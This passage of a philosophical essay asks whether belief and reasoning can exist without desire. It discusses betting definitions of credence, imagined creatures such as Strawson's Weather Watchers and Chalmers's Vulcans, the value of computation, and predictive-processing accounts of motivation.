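### Defining belief by what it makes us do

That indifferent agent is a problem for another view, that belief and desire are distinct but neither can exist alone. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that the degree of a belief is, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. *Probabilism*, from a course text on decision theory, gives the simplest version. A person believes something to degree *x* if she would pay up to £*x* for a bet that pays £1 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay at most 67p for such a bet on rain believes to degree 0.67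 that it will rain.

Prices are a crude guide, because an extra pound matters more to some people than to others. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, therefore states the rule in terms of how much a person values each outcome:

credence in rain = (value of the bet − value of $0) / (value of $1 − value of $0).

Suppose the bookkeeper values $1 at 1 and $0 at 0. If she values the bet at two thirds, her credence in rain is two thirds. Now suppose she becomes indifferent to everything and values $1, $0 and the bet all at 5. The formula gives (5 − 5)/(5 − 5), which is undefined. Her choices are consistent with any credence, because she would value the bet at 5 whether she was certain of rain or certain of sunshine.

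Several philosophers treat this connection with action as part of what belief is. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines desire as a disposition to do what one believes will fulfil it, and belief as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Lewis likewise identified beliefs by what they cause in combination with desires. This doesn't conflict with his defence of Hume, because he could consistently say that no belief requires any particular desire and that a creature with no desires would have no beliefs, just as a choir needs singers but no particular singer.

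Such definitions are attractive because they explain how a belief differs from a mere picture. A street map on a wall represents the town without giving the wall any beliefs about it, whereas a driver who steers by a map in her head believes that the streets run that way. The definitions also work for animals that can't speak, since a dog's barking up a tree and its evident desire to get the squirrel show where it thinks the squirrel is. But if a creature has no desires, its actions can't satisfy or frustrate any, so Stalnaker's definition gives us no way to distinguish a belief that it is raining from a belief that it is dry.

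### Beliefs that no bet could reveal

Our being unable to measure a creature's beliefs doesn't show that it has none. *Probabilism* compares offering people bets to putting objects on a balance. On a space station, a balance can't show which of two objects would be heavier on Earth, because nothing presses down on the pans, but the objects still differ in mass. Bets might likewise fail to reveal the beliefs of a totally indifferent creature, even if it has them.

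Elliott separates two questions that this step conflates: what entitles us to put numbers on beliefs, and what it is to have beliefs. He thinks the answers are connected. If two people believe the same thing with different strengths, whatever makes this so should also explain why we can give the stronger belief a higher number. He finds the best explanation in how beliefs combine with preferences. But he agrees that a person's beliefs can't consist only of her present preferences. He is persuaded by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek's example of an imagined monk who is indifferent among all things, and adds that many theories that link belief closely to preference allow for such a monk.

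On one such theory, a state is a belief if it *would* guide action if the creature wanted something. If the bookkeeper without wants would take an umbrella once given a wish to stay dry, she already believes that it will rain. But giving her the wish might alter the belief. Using bets to measure confidence raises a similar problem, which Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) discuss in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*. A man may be confident that he will sleep well tonight, but he would lie awake if he staked his savings on it, so the odds he would accept don't reflect his confidence.

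Another theory, which Lewis himself held about mental states in general, classifies a state by what it typically does in creatures of the same kind. The bookkeeper's state counts as a belief about rain because a state like it leads most people to find an umbrella, even though it does nothing in her. On this theory, a person could lose every desire and still have beliefs. But a whole species that had never wanted anything would have no beliefs, because no state in its members would typically do what beliefs do. Desire would still be part of what belief is, even if a particular believer had none.

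Some accounts of belief rely much less on action. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so, and to look there when she wants a beer. She will also tend to feel surprised if she finds none, and to infer that the fridge isn't empty. If she lost all her wants, she would stop going to the fridge for beer and offering it to guests, but she could still be surprised and draw the inference. Schwitzgebel thinks that the more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more accurate it is to say that she has the belief. The woman without wants might be one of the in-between cases he allows for, where it is not quite right to say either that she believes there is beer in the fridge or that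 she doesn't.

Accounts based on judgement need even less. Descartes's account of belief as assent requires a will but doesn't mention desire. Hume, the founder of the Humean theory of motivation, thought that a belief was an idea that felt stronger or livelier than something merely imagined, and his account doesn't mention desire either.

According to Schwitzgebel, most philosophers of mind think that believing something means representing it in some way. They then have to explain how a belief differs from a supposition, which also represents something. Ramsey's followers can say that we act on beliefs but not on suppositions. Beliefs and suppositions also respond differently to evidence. If the bookkeeper merely supposes, for the sake of argument, that the office is warm, she can keep supposing it while she shivers. If she believes it, feeling the cold will normally change her mind. This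 is Smith's own test for belief, and it doesn't involve wanting. The test isn't sufficient, because a thermometer's reading also changes when the room gets cold, and thermometers don't have beliefs. But a creature that could also remember what it had perceived, notice contradictions and draw conclusions would be very different from a thermometer. Anyone who denies that it has beliefs needs a better reason than its indifference to bets.

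There may even be a way to measure the credences of a creature that is indifferent to every outcome. Suppose an urn contains two red balls and one black one. If the creature gives equal credence to drawing each ball, and judges rain exactly as likely as drawing a red one, then its credence in rain is two thirds. This comparison uses no prizes. We might never learn the answer, since telling us would be an action, but that doesn't prevent the creature from making the comparison. So the simple bet shows that the creature's *choices* reveal no credences. Whether it could have credences depends on whether judging and comparing can occur without motivation, which the betting formula doesn't settle.

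Desire seems to need belief more than belief needs desire. A creature that could represent nothing would not know how to satisfy its wants, and on Stalnaker's definition it would have no wants at all. But a newborn baby is hungry before it has any idea that milk will help. If desire is a kind of reward-based learning, as Schroeder thinks, or a tendency to feel pleased or displeased, as Strawson thinks, the baby may want something without any belief about how to get it. Its motivation still involves some cognition, however, because it can feel its hunger and taste the milk.

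## Thought experiments that remove one faculty

Philosophers haven't been able to settle by definition whether belief or desire could exist without the other, so they also describe imaginary creatures that have one and lack the other. They start with an ordinary mind, take away one faculty and ask what remains. We can call this an amputation thought experiment. Because the creature exists only in a description, we can't examine it to confirm that desire is gone, and a word such as "curious" or "careful" may still imply some. So it helps to ask whether each creature can still pay attention and draw conclusions, and if it can, what makes it do so.

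### Schopenhauer and Nietzsche

Arthur Schopenhauer argued in 1844 that the will is the core of every mind and that the intellect is its instrument. By "will" he meant wishing, fearing, hoping, loving and hating as well as deciding, so removing the will in his sense would remove motivation, volition and affect together.

Schopenhauer argues mainly by comparing animals. He thinks we are certain that a polyp wants to live, though we can only guess what it knows. In his view, the intellect grows weaker from humans down to insects but the will stays complete, since even a tiny insect wants things as decidedly as a person does. He concludes that wanting is the basis of all consciousness, and that each species has the intellect its wants require, just as it has the claws or hooves it needs to satisfy them.

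Schopenhauer does not describe an animal that wants things without any cognition, since he says animals must have ideas of some kind to desire or fear anything. He also attributes differences in what animals want to their intellects, so it is hard to see what could count against his claim that the will itself is the same in all of them.

He has better evidence that will and intellect are distinct. A man eagerly enters into a contract, begins to have doubts, and assures himself that he would do the same again. Then the other party breaks the contract, and he is astonished to feel relieved. He has to learn what he wanted by watching his own reactions, as he would with a stranger. The example shows that people can want something without knowing that they want it, although the man still has to know that there is a contract.

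Schopenhauer compares the will to a strong blind man, and the intellect to a lame man who can see and rides on his shoulders. Usually the intellect only guides the will toward its goals. But in rare moments, such as when a gifted person is absorbed in a work of art, Schopenhauer thinks the intellect breaks free of the will and becomes a clear mirror of the world. In this state, he says, a person has no wants, fears or decisions but still perceives, more clearly than before.

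Attention seems to survive, since the person goes on looking, but it is unclear what sustains it. Schopenhauer also says that knowing, unlike willing, always takes some effort, because we have to fix our attention. If this effort comes from the will, a woman absorbed in a painting has lost only her everyday concerns and still has her will. He could reply that the painting holds her attention without effort. But he considers contemplation a form of perceiving, as opposed to reasoning with concepts, so it is at best an example of perceiving without a will. Contemplation is also temporary, and he believes that great intellects occur only in people with vehement wills.

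Friedrich Nietzsche called Schopenhauer his great teacher but thought that this will-less knower was a myth. In *The Genealogy of Morals*, he compares it to an eye that looks in no particular direction. He says that we can see and know only from a perspective, and that the more emotions we bring to a thing, the more complete our idea of it will be. Eliminating the will and every emotion, if we could do it, would in his view be "intellectual castration". He thinks that to be objective is to have one's pros and cons under control, and so be able to switch between them and learn from the differences. A man reviewing a rival's book might read it first with envy, which helps him find the weak arguments, and then with admiration, which helps him see what is original. He may then know the book better than a reader who felt nothing.

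Nietzsche's claim about perspectives doesn't establish that a knower needs wants. An eye has a direction because it is in a head that faces one way. A woman woken by a bang hears it from the perspective of her bedroom before she cares what it was. Her knowledge and concepts also affect how she understands it. So a knower must have a point of view, but it may not need wants to have one. And if more emotions make our idea of a thing more complete, having no emotions might leave us with a poor idea of it rather than no idea at all.

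Nietzsche has a better argument when he says that an eye must actively interpret what it receives to see *something*. A mind without a will would see nothing if interpreting were a kind of willing, but he doesn't show that it is. Much interpretation is involuntary, as when we can't help reading a word on a sign. Even his metaphor of castration allows for a mind that works without a will, since a castrated horse can still pull a cart.

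### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson removes action instead of desire. His Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they can't move their bodies and have no disposition to behave in any way. Strawson then removes mental action too, so the Watchers have thoughts and feelings but can't start any of them. They also know they can't affect the weather. He holds that they still want it to be sunny or wet, and concludes that wanting something can't consist in being disposed to act.

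A Watcher can't decide to concentrate, but a thunderclap could still catch her attention. She could also come to expect rain when she sees dark clouds, without doing anything to reach that conclusion, which fits Strawson's view that most thinking happens to us. A long calculation might be beyond her if each step needs a fresh effort. So the Watchers are a plausible example of brief reasoning without volition.

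Strawson's Weather Watchers are a poor example of reasoning without motivation. He stipulates that they are deeply interested in the weather, and although this interest can't move their bodies, it presumably keeps their attention on the sky.

In a reply included in *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker doubt that the Watchers have lost every disposition to act. They imagine one called Wendy, who would love a snow shower and hates the idea of rain. Suppose she came to think that picturing snow would help bring it about, and that she could picture things at will. It seems that she would then picture snow, but that she wouldn't picture rain if she thought the same about rain. The difference must come from what Wendy is like now. Döring and Eker infer that she already has a disposition to act, though it can never show itself.

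The standard theory of conditionals raises a technical problem here, because it makes any conditional that starts from an impossible supposition trivially true. Wendy is by nature incapable of picturing anything at will, so "If Wendy could, she would picture rain" would be as true as the sentence about snow. Döring and Eker reject this part of the theory, and the example gives them some reason to.

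They still deny that Wendy has desires. In their view, nobody can desire something while sure that nothing she could do in any possible situation would help bring it about. They say Wendy has a wish instead, like a music lover's wish that Mozart had lived into his seventies. But they also say that a wish involves an inclination to act, as a desire does. So on their account Wendy keeps some motivation, and Strawson has only made sure that it never has any effect.

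They also hold that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case. A blog post, *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), objects that desires would then disappear and return whenever a person's beliefs changed. It compares this to saying that a magnetic field vanishes when someone breaks the compass and returns when someone brings a new one. The objection also applies to the distinction between wishes and desires. If Wendy believed for a minute that she could summon snow, her wish would become a desire and then a wish again, though she liked snow just as much throughout.

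In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) sides with Strawson and looks for human examples. A man's best friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a strange substance on a distant planet, is water. The man wants his friend to be right. Once he understands the paper, he also earnestly wants Torter to be water, though he has no interest of his own in Torter and can't affect what it is made of. Milligan says such a desire has a "borrowed seriousness".

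An opponent will say that the man *would* act if he believed it would help, so he is disposed to act after all. Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to come by. By the same reasoning, Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to believe it was desirable. Milligan therefore proposes that the conditions that trigger a disposition may not include a change in someone's beliefs about what is desirable or about which acts would bring about what he desires. He also accepts Strawson's rule that they may not include turning something into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone assembled it into a man like him.

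By Milligan's rule, Wendy has no disposition to picture snow, because she would first have to change her mind about what picturing it can do. But the rule also has odd results in ordinary cases. A thirsty guest in a strange house would go to the kitchen if he learned that there was a tap there. By Milligan's rule, he isn't yet disposed to go there, only disposed to *become* disposed to go. Milligan accepts such results, though he notes that some of Strawson's commentators consider the distinction a quibble, citing Smith's *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (1998). He replies that the distinction matters in ethics, because a man with a disposition to cruelty is corrupt, whereas a man who would acquire one in bad company is at worst weak.

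Even if Milligan is right, his examples show only that a person can have a particular desire without a disposition to act on it. The man in the story still has other motivation, which led him to read a paper about Torter.

### Bilgrami's passive subject

In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), Akeel Bilgrami imagines a similar creature but argues that it could not think at all, whereas Strawson would say that it could still think about the weather. Bilgrami's creature is a wholly passive subject, an extreme version of Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel, who can hardly bring himself to get out of bed. Oblomov at least makes plans, but Bilgrami's subject is passive even in his own mind, where things merely happen.

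His reason is that beliefs and desires are commitments. A woman who believes that the shop shuts at five is committed to thinking that it will be shut at six. If she catches herself planning to go at six, she must be ready to admit her mistake and try to do better. A subject who can't try to do anything can't try to do better, and so has no commitments and therefore no beliefs. Bilgrami therefore holds that thought constitutively depends on agency.

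Whether attention and inference survive in this subject depends on what we require of them. A Weather Watcher who expects snow and then sees rain will stop expecting snow without effort. Bilgrami can reasonably reply that she has merely exchanged one state for another, and that she corrects a mistake only if she believes she made one. But perhaps she could believe this too, since she might be surprised by the rain and realise that she was wrong about the clouds. She still can't resolve to look at clouds more carefully in future. The disagreement is therefore about whether a thinker must be able to do something about her mistakes or need only recognise them.

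Bilgrami's answer already follows from his theory of belief, and Strawson's from his view that most thinking happens to us. Imagining the passive subject therefore doesn't much help someone who hasn't already chosen between the two views.

If Bilgrami is right, the bookkeeper who lost every want and could no longer try to do anything would have no beliefs about her ledger. But she might need very little motivation to have such beliefs. A creature that never felt hunger, ambition or affection could meet Bilgrami's requirement if it would still try to correct its beliefs when it found them inconsistent.

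### Wanting without feeling

Other thought experiments remove feeling but leave action intact. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, describes the Neutrals, who are exactly like us except that they can never experience pleasure or displeasure. When a Neutral sees his baby crawling towards a busy street, he rushes to stop it. He experiences vivid sights and sounds and focuses intensely on the baby, but he doesn't feel afraid. If he later imagines what might have happened, he feels no horror. Neutrals laugh and cry when we would, so an observer couldn't tell them from us.

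Nine days later, in *Galen got there first* (2005), Sinhababu reported that Strawson had already invented such creatures and called them Aldebaranians. They have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. They also have what Strawson calls "M states", which combine with their beliefs to make them move in ways that look purposeful.

Sinhababu thinks that Neutrals act, but that the states moving them aren't desires, because a desire must be connected with pleasure or displeasure in some way. One commenter on his post didn't share this intuition and was willing to say that Neutrals have desires. The commenter also invented the reverse case, the Listful, who feel pleased at the thought of what they like and happy when they get it, but are no more likely to pursue it than anything else. Sinhababu replied that the Listful clearly lack desires, though he admitted Neutrals were a harder case.

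The Neutrals and the Listful together make a kind of imaginary double dissociation, since the Neutrals have motivation without affect and the Listful have affect without motivation. This supports treating motivation and affect as distinct, whichever of them we call desire. But the Neutrals don't show whether reasoning needs motivation, because Sinhababu leaves their motivation intact. The father is still motivated to protect the baby, which is why he attends to it and works out that it is in danger.

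Another commenter didn't accept that Neutrals could exist. He thought that a creature without emotional feelings couldn't think, and so couldn't behave as we do. He gave little argument for this, but his reaction shows that not everyone finds the description coherent.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, goes further and removes both action and feeling. He agrees with Strawson that wanting something isn't a disposition to act, but says Strawson gives no good reason for tying it to pleasure instead. People often want things they don't expect to enjoy. If the cleaners at your office door say they want to empty your bin, you don't suppose they are looking forward to it. Roughley suggests that to want something is to have an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case that …". He treats acting to bring the thing about, feeling pleased when it happens, daydreaming about it and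 noticing whatever relates to it as only typical effects of this attitude.

To support this, Roughley imagines the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity to act and to feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but the result doesn't affect how they feel. Roughley thinks they still want things, though perhaps not in the everyday sense. He also says that the capacity for belief can't be removed, because a creature can't want something to be the case unless it has a conception of things being the case. But he thinks believing may not depend on wanting.

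The attitude that remains is hard to distinguish from a supposition. A mathematician who writes "let *n* be an even number" has no wish for *n* to be even. If a Watcher thinks "let it snow", but the thought never moves her, pleases her or draws her attention to the clouds, we need some other reason to say she wants snow. Roughley can answer that she sets a standard and counts the weather as meeting or failing it. But a clerk can check letters against a size limit without wanting them to be small.

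If that is right, the Disaffected Watchers no longer want anything, and they come closer than any of the other creatures to reasoning without motivation. They observe the sky, remember the standard and compare the two. But Roughley may have left them some motivation, because he says that they *carry on* setting standards without saying what makes them continue.

### Whether Vulcans matter morally

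The best-known creatures without feelings are David Chalmers's Vulcans, from *Reality+* (2022). Chalmers uses them, an extreme version of Mr Spock's people in *Star Trek*, to ask which minds matter morally. They consciously see, hear and think, but they have no affect. They may still pursue goals, such as advancing science, but they take no pleasure in success.

When we imagine a Vulcan, we can easily remove too little. Removing bodily pleasure and pain isn't enough, because a man whose whole body is numb may still be glad that he survived a car crash. The Vulcan can't be glad. He may still judge that one outcome is better than another, but his hopes and fears, if he has any, can't be pleasant or unpleasant. If we picture him dreading his death, we will naturally conclude that it would be wrong to kill him, but we will have based that conclusion on a feeling he doesn't have.

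Chalmers thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill a Vulcan just to save time on the way to work. He therefore rejects the view that a being has moral status (matters for its own sake) only if it can feel pleasure or suffer. In his view, consciousness is enough for moral status, with or without affect.

Luke Roelofs proposes a position between these two in "Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans". He agrees that a being may matter without being able to enjoy or suffer anything, but denies that every conscious being matters. He bases moral status on *motivating* consciousness, meaning any conscious experience that presents its subject with reasons to act. Suppose one Vulcan experiences her unfinished proof as a reason to go back to her desk, while another sees colours and follows proofs but never experiences anything as a reason to act. On Roelofs's view, only the first has moral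 status.

I find it plausible that this describes a real difference between them, because we can help or hinder the first Vulcan in what she is trying to do, while the second isn't trying to do anything.

 

Someone might still regret the loss of a mind that could follow proofs, but that is a different thing from wronging her.

The second Vulcan resembles the bookkeeper without wants. Roelofs's principle concerns reasons to act, so it doesn't imply that she can't recognize reasons to believe. She might see that a proof is valid but have no inclination to write it down. The principle doesn't show that such a being is possible, only how to treat her if she is.

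In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that autonomy is one basis for moral status, and that an autonomous being could have moral status even if nothing could be good or bad for her. His example is Artemis, who can reflect on what to do and isn't blindly led by her impulses. On Harry Frankfurt's theory, a person reflects in this way when she forms desires about her own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. On Gary Watson's, she can also weigh actions she doesn't yet want to take. Mogensen assumes that reflection involves judgements about what is good or what one ought to do, and that these judgements can guide behaviour.

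Artemis, like the Neutrals, still has motivation. On Frankfurt's theory, she has desires by definition. Watson's theory may require only judgements, but something has to move her to act on them, and Hume's followers would say that it must be a desire. If she has desires, it is also harder to deny that she has welfare, because on one common theory someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want.

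### What imagining a creature can prove

People who make these arguments treat our ability to describe a creature as evidence that it could exist. Antoine Arnauld pointed out the weakness in this reasoning in 1641, when Descartes claimed that his mind could exist without his body because he could clearly conceive of one without the other. Arnauld replied that someone may be certain that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, or even suppose that some right-angled triangles don't obey it. They can suppose this only because they haven't worked out everything that follows from having a right angle.

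Reasoning without motivation might be impossible in the same way, and we would have to fill in the details to find out. To add up a column, the bookkeeper without wants must keep her eyes on it, remember the running total and notice when a figure looks wrong. We can describe her doing all this without wanting anything. After years of practice, her eyes move down the page out of habit, and an odd figure catches her attention as a loud noise would. This description contains no obvious contradiction. A critic who insists that whatever keeps her looking at the column is a want needs a reason for calling it one, other than that it keeps her looking.

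Our own wants can also mislead us when we imagine her. Anyone who pictures her thoughts following one another down the column is also keeping their own attention on it, and may credit her with persistence that is really theirs. She may therefore be easier to imagine than she should be, though this doesn't prove that she is impossible, since people who are awake can imagine being asleep.

Disagreements among philosophers are another reason for caution. Strawson and Bilgrami consider much the same passive mind, but only Strawson finds thoughts in it. Sinhababu and his commenters disagree about whether Neutrals have desires and whether they could think. In such cases people may be reporting what they mean by "thought" or "desire" rather than what could exist. Roughley also warns against generalising from our own case. The fact that our wants come with feelings and actions doesn't show that all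 wants must, and finding one of our wants without them doesn't show that a creature could have only wants of that kind.

Thought experiments are most useful against definitions. If wanting something is by definition being disposed to act, then nobody could coherently describe a creature that wants things but has no such disposition. The Weather Watchers count against that definition whether or not such creatures could arise in nature. Showing that a mind could reason without motivation is harder, because the description has to stay coherent however much detail we add.

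## Whether a reasoner needs goals to decide what to think about

In the thought experiments, the bookkeeper without wants could add up a column because someone gave it to her. Left alone, she would also have to choose what to think about, since no one has time to think about everything. She could check the column again, work out last year's total or count the ruled lines on the page. If only a want can make one of these worth doing before the others, a mind without wants might have every ability reasoning requires and still make no progress. This argument comes mostly from people who design reasoning machines, because they have to specify how the machine picks its next step.

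### The athymhormic AI

In *The athymhormic AI*, a post to the futurist mailing list extropy-chat, Smigrodzki (2005) predicted that the first useful general AI would have little motivation of its own. A week earlier he had argued that an AI built only to form accurate beliefs, "like a cortex without much else", was unlikely to turn against its owners. Human brains have complex circuitry that produces motivation, and he doubted that a machine without such circuitry would develop goals. Then he read that patients with athymhormia, another name for loss of psychic self-activation, have essentially normal intelligence when someone prompts them. If people can stay intelligent after losing their drive, perhaps a designer could build an intelligent machine that has none.

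Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, disagreed two hours later in a reply with the same title (Yudkowsky, 2005). He said a mind can't think well without utilities, which measure how much it values each outcome, because it has to decide what to think about, where to use its computing power and how much a piece of information is worth. He didn't know how to build an efficient estimator of real-world probabilities without adding a system that weighs expected utility.

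If the patients really do have normal intelligence, he said, most people must steer their thinking by instinct and not by conscious desires. If he developed athymhormia himself, he thought he might lose only the techniques he was still practising deliberately and drop to "the intelligence of Eliezer-2004", since whatever he had learned more than a year before was already a reflex. In his view, evolution gave humans a jumble of separate mechanisms, so damage can disable the goal system for eating and spare the one for thinking. He thought a well-designed AI would use one system for both. An AI that could become athymhormic would be so inefficient that it would either lose out to its rivals or its design would change until the condition was no longer possible.

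Yudkowsky is right that brain-damaged people are a poor guide to what engineers can build. But his explanation makes his claim hard to test on people. Whenever a patient who wants nothing thinks well, he can say that a hidden goal system for thinking has survived. To support this, he would need independent evidence of such a system, such as the patient thinking harder when more is at stake.

He also concedes a good deal in his remark about reflexes. If old habits of reasoning would survive the loss of his desires, they depend on desire causally, and mostly on desires he had in the past.

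### What a thought is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already worked out a formula for the sort of decision Yudkowsky described. They built on Ronald Howard's theory of how much someone gains by reducing their uncertainty. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that Howard dealt with information from outside, and that Russell and Wefald applied his idea to information that a mind produces by thinking.

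*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition from 1991. The value of a computation is the improvement in the quality of a decision that the thinker can expect from doing it and continuing in the best way, minus the cost. The calculation is simpler if the thinker will stop after one step:

value of thinking = expected value of the best choice after thinking − value of the best choice now − cost of thinking.

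Suppose a man can have either £10 or a box of old stamps. The stamps are equally likely to be worth £0 or £16, and he can find out which by spending £1 worth of time with a catalogue. If he doesn't look, the stamps are worth £8 to him on average, so he takes the £10. If he does look, half the time he will take stamps worth £16 and half the time he will take the £10, for an average of £13. Thinking therefore gains him £3 and costs £1, for a net gain of £2.

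| Sure option | Stamps | Best choice now | Average after thinking | Net value of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 16 | 10 | 13 | +2 |
| 10 | 0 or 8 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 10 | 10 either way | 10 | 10 | −1 |

In the second row, he would take the cash whatever he found in the catalogue, so looking is a waste of time even though he is just as uncertain as before. In the third, he cares a tenth as much about money but finds the catalogue as tedious as before. If his wants shrink to a fraction *k* of their original strength, the net value of thinking is 3*k* − 1, which is negative when *k* is below a third. So a person whose wants were fading would stop checking the catalogue long before his wants disappeared, provided he still found effort as unpleasant as ever. Drug experiments on mental effort can test predictions of this kind.

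In the last row, every outcome is worth the same, so thinking only uses up time and effort. But this assumes that the thinker still minds losing them. To a man who was indifferent to everything, including wasted time, thinking would be worth exactly as much as not thinking. According to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), the thinker stops whenever no computation has a positive value, which covers this case. That rule is sensible for most purposes, but it doesn't follow from anything the indifferent man values. He would do equally well by his own standards if he went on thinking about stamps indefinitely. The formula shows that he has no reason to think, but not that he is unable to.

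Working out what a thought is worth also takes thought, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* reports that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. The usual remedy is to look only one step ahead. This takes more work than choosing computations at random, but random choice gives the worst results, so Yudkowsky was right that a reasoner with no guidance would be at a disadvantage. But every reasoner has to rely on shortcuts at some level, and a shortcut can work without depending on what the reasoner wants. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers who train a model to think briefly about easy problems and at length about hard ones shape its habits through their own preferences for speed and accuracy, whether or not the model has any preferences.

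Even a machine that used utilities might not want anything. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Robin Hill denies that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, wants to win. Its programmers had a goal and wrote it into the code. She defines an act of volition as whatever produces a goal, and finds no such act in a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. If she is right, Yudkowsky's argument shows that efficient thinkers need utilities but not that they need a will. A utility that guides a machine's thinking might still count as motivation in the broad sense defined earlier.

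### Wanting only to know

In Russell and Wefald's formula, thinking has value only when it improves decisions. But people think about distant galaxies and the distribution of prime numbers, which don't affect what they will choose. A defender of Smigrodzki could therefore give his AI a purely epistemic goal, such as reducing its uncertainty. Thinking would then be worthwhile even if the AI didn't care about money, survival or anyone's approval. Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, similarly proposed curiosity as an AI's default motivation early in its life, and said that without it the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

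A creature with this goal still has some motivation, since it prefers knowing to not knowing. It would show that a mind can reason without appetites or ambitions, but not that it can reason without wanting anything.

The harder problem is deciding which questions matter. Suppose the bookkeeper's only remaining goal is to reduce her uncertainty. She can look at a tossed coin in a box or open a letter to learn whether her firm is insolvent, which she thinks is 10 per cent likely. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. She has 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin but only 0.47 about the firm, because she is already fairly confident that it is solvent. She would therefore look at the coin first.

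A reasoner who cares only about reducing her total uncertainty might do better if she looked further ahead. She would often prefer a general theory to an isolated fact, because learning how tides work, for example, answers thousands of questions about particular harbours. This is probably the best defence of a purely epistemic goal. But the total depends on which questions she counts, and if she counts the position of every grain of sand on a beach, she may spend her life locating grains of sand.

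Somebody has to list or weight the questions a reasoner might think about, but it needn't be the reasoner herself. An employer could give her questions, or she could have been born with a tendency to notice certain things, as babies notice faces. She needs her own preferences only if she has to judge which truths are worth having.

Once something has set a reasoner a question, her beliefs may guide much of her choice of what to think about next. A computer can find any proof in a formal system, without utilities, by trying every string of symbols in order of length. But with 20 symbols, there are about 10<sup>130</sup> strings that are 100 symbols long, so the search would never finish in practice. A mathematician avoids this by recognising which steps are likely to lead somewhere. That is a judgement about how proofs work, and a person could be good at it whether or not she cared about the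 theorem.

### Preferences written as predictions

Some neuroscientists would reject the contrast between beliefs and targets. Karl Friston's theory of active inference treats perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between the brain's predictions and its sensory input. The brain can revise a prediction to fit the world or move the body so that the prediction comes true. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, illustrate the idea with a hungry rat. On this account, the rat presses a lever for food because it expects not to be hungry later, and so expects to press. If wanting is a kind of predicting, it isn't obvious that anyone could remove a creature's wants without changing its beliefs.

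The best-known objection is the dark room problem. A creature that only tried to avoid prediction errors could go into a dark, silent room, correctly predict darkness and silence, and stay there. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that this is a serious problem and that the solutions within this kind of theory either don't fit the evidence or require an impossible amount of computation.

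Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, reply that critics and defenders have confused two theories. In the older one, which they call optimistic, the creature predicts good things, such as a full stomach, and won't revise those predictions. When it gets hungry in the dark room, its prediction fails, so it has to go out and eat. This theory does replace desires with predictions.

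But one state is then supposed to serve as both a belief and a desire, and Yon and colleagues point out that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. Defenders say that the brain gives the prediction about the mug extra weight, or "precision", and temporarily gives less to sensory information about the hand. Yet people can watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Addiction is also hard to explain if desires are just expectations, because people may feel compelled to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy.

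Junker and colleagues describe a later objection from Klein, about learning. Suppose a woman's thirst leads her to drink because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". She has to keep this prediction despite contrary evidence, or a long thirsty walk would teach her that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But if she hears that the water is contaminated, she has to abandon the prediction immediately. She would need an enormous set of rules for when to keep such predictions and when to drop them. If she has desires as well as beliefs, she can just stop wanting the water.

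Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, think a good answer to these objections starts from the idea that some predictions take priority over others. Junker and colleagues worry about what sets the priorities, because if the creature adjusts them as it sees fit, the theory has implicitly reintroduced desire.

The newer theory, which Friston and others introduced in 2015, lets a creature compare plans before it acts. It scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

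expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk.

Ambiguity is high when the observations the plan would lead to reveal little about the true state of things. Risk is high when the outcomes the creature expects from the plan differ from those it prefers. The theory represents these preferences as probabilities. For example, a man who wants coffee has a "prior" that gives coffee a probability of 0.9. He has a 0.8 chance of getting coffee if he goes to the kitchen and a 0.05 chance if he stays in his chair. The standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another gives a risk of 0.04 for the kitchen and 1.99 for the chair, so he goes to the kitchen if the plans are equally ambiguous.

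According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), active inference tries to dispense with the notion of reward, though researchers have largely overlooked how to specify an agent's preferences. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) cites research that finds active inference differs from a related approach, control as inference, mainly in how reward enters the model. Active inference uses prior beliefs about outcomes, while control as inference adds a separate variable for whether things went optimally. Reward therefore seems only to have moved to another part of the model.

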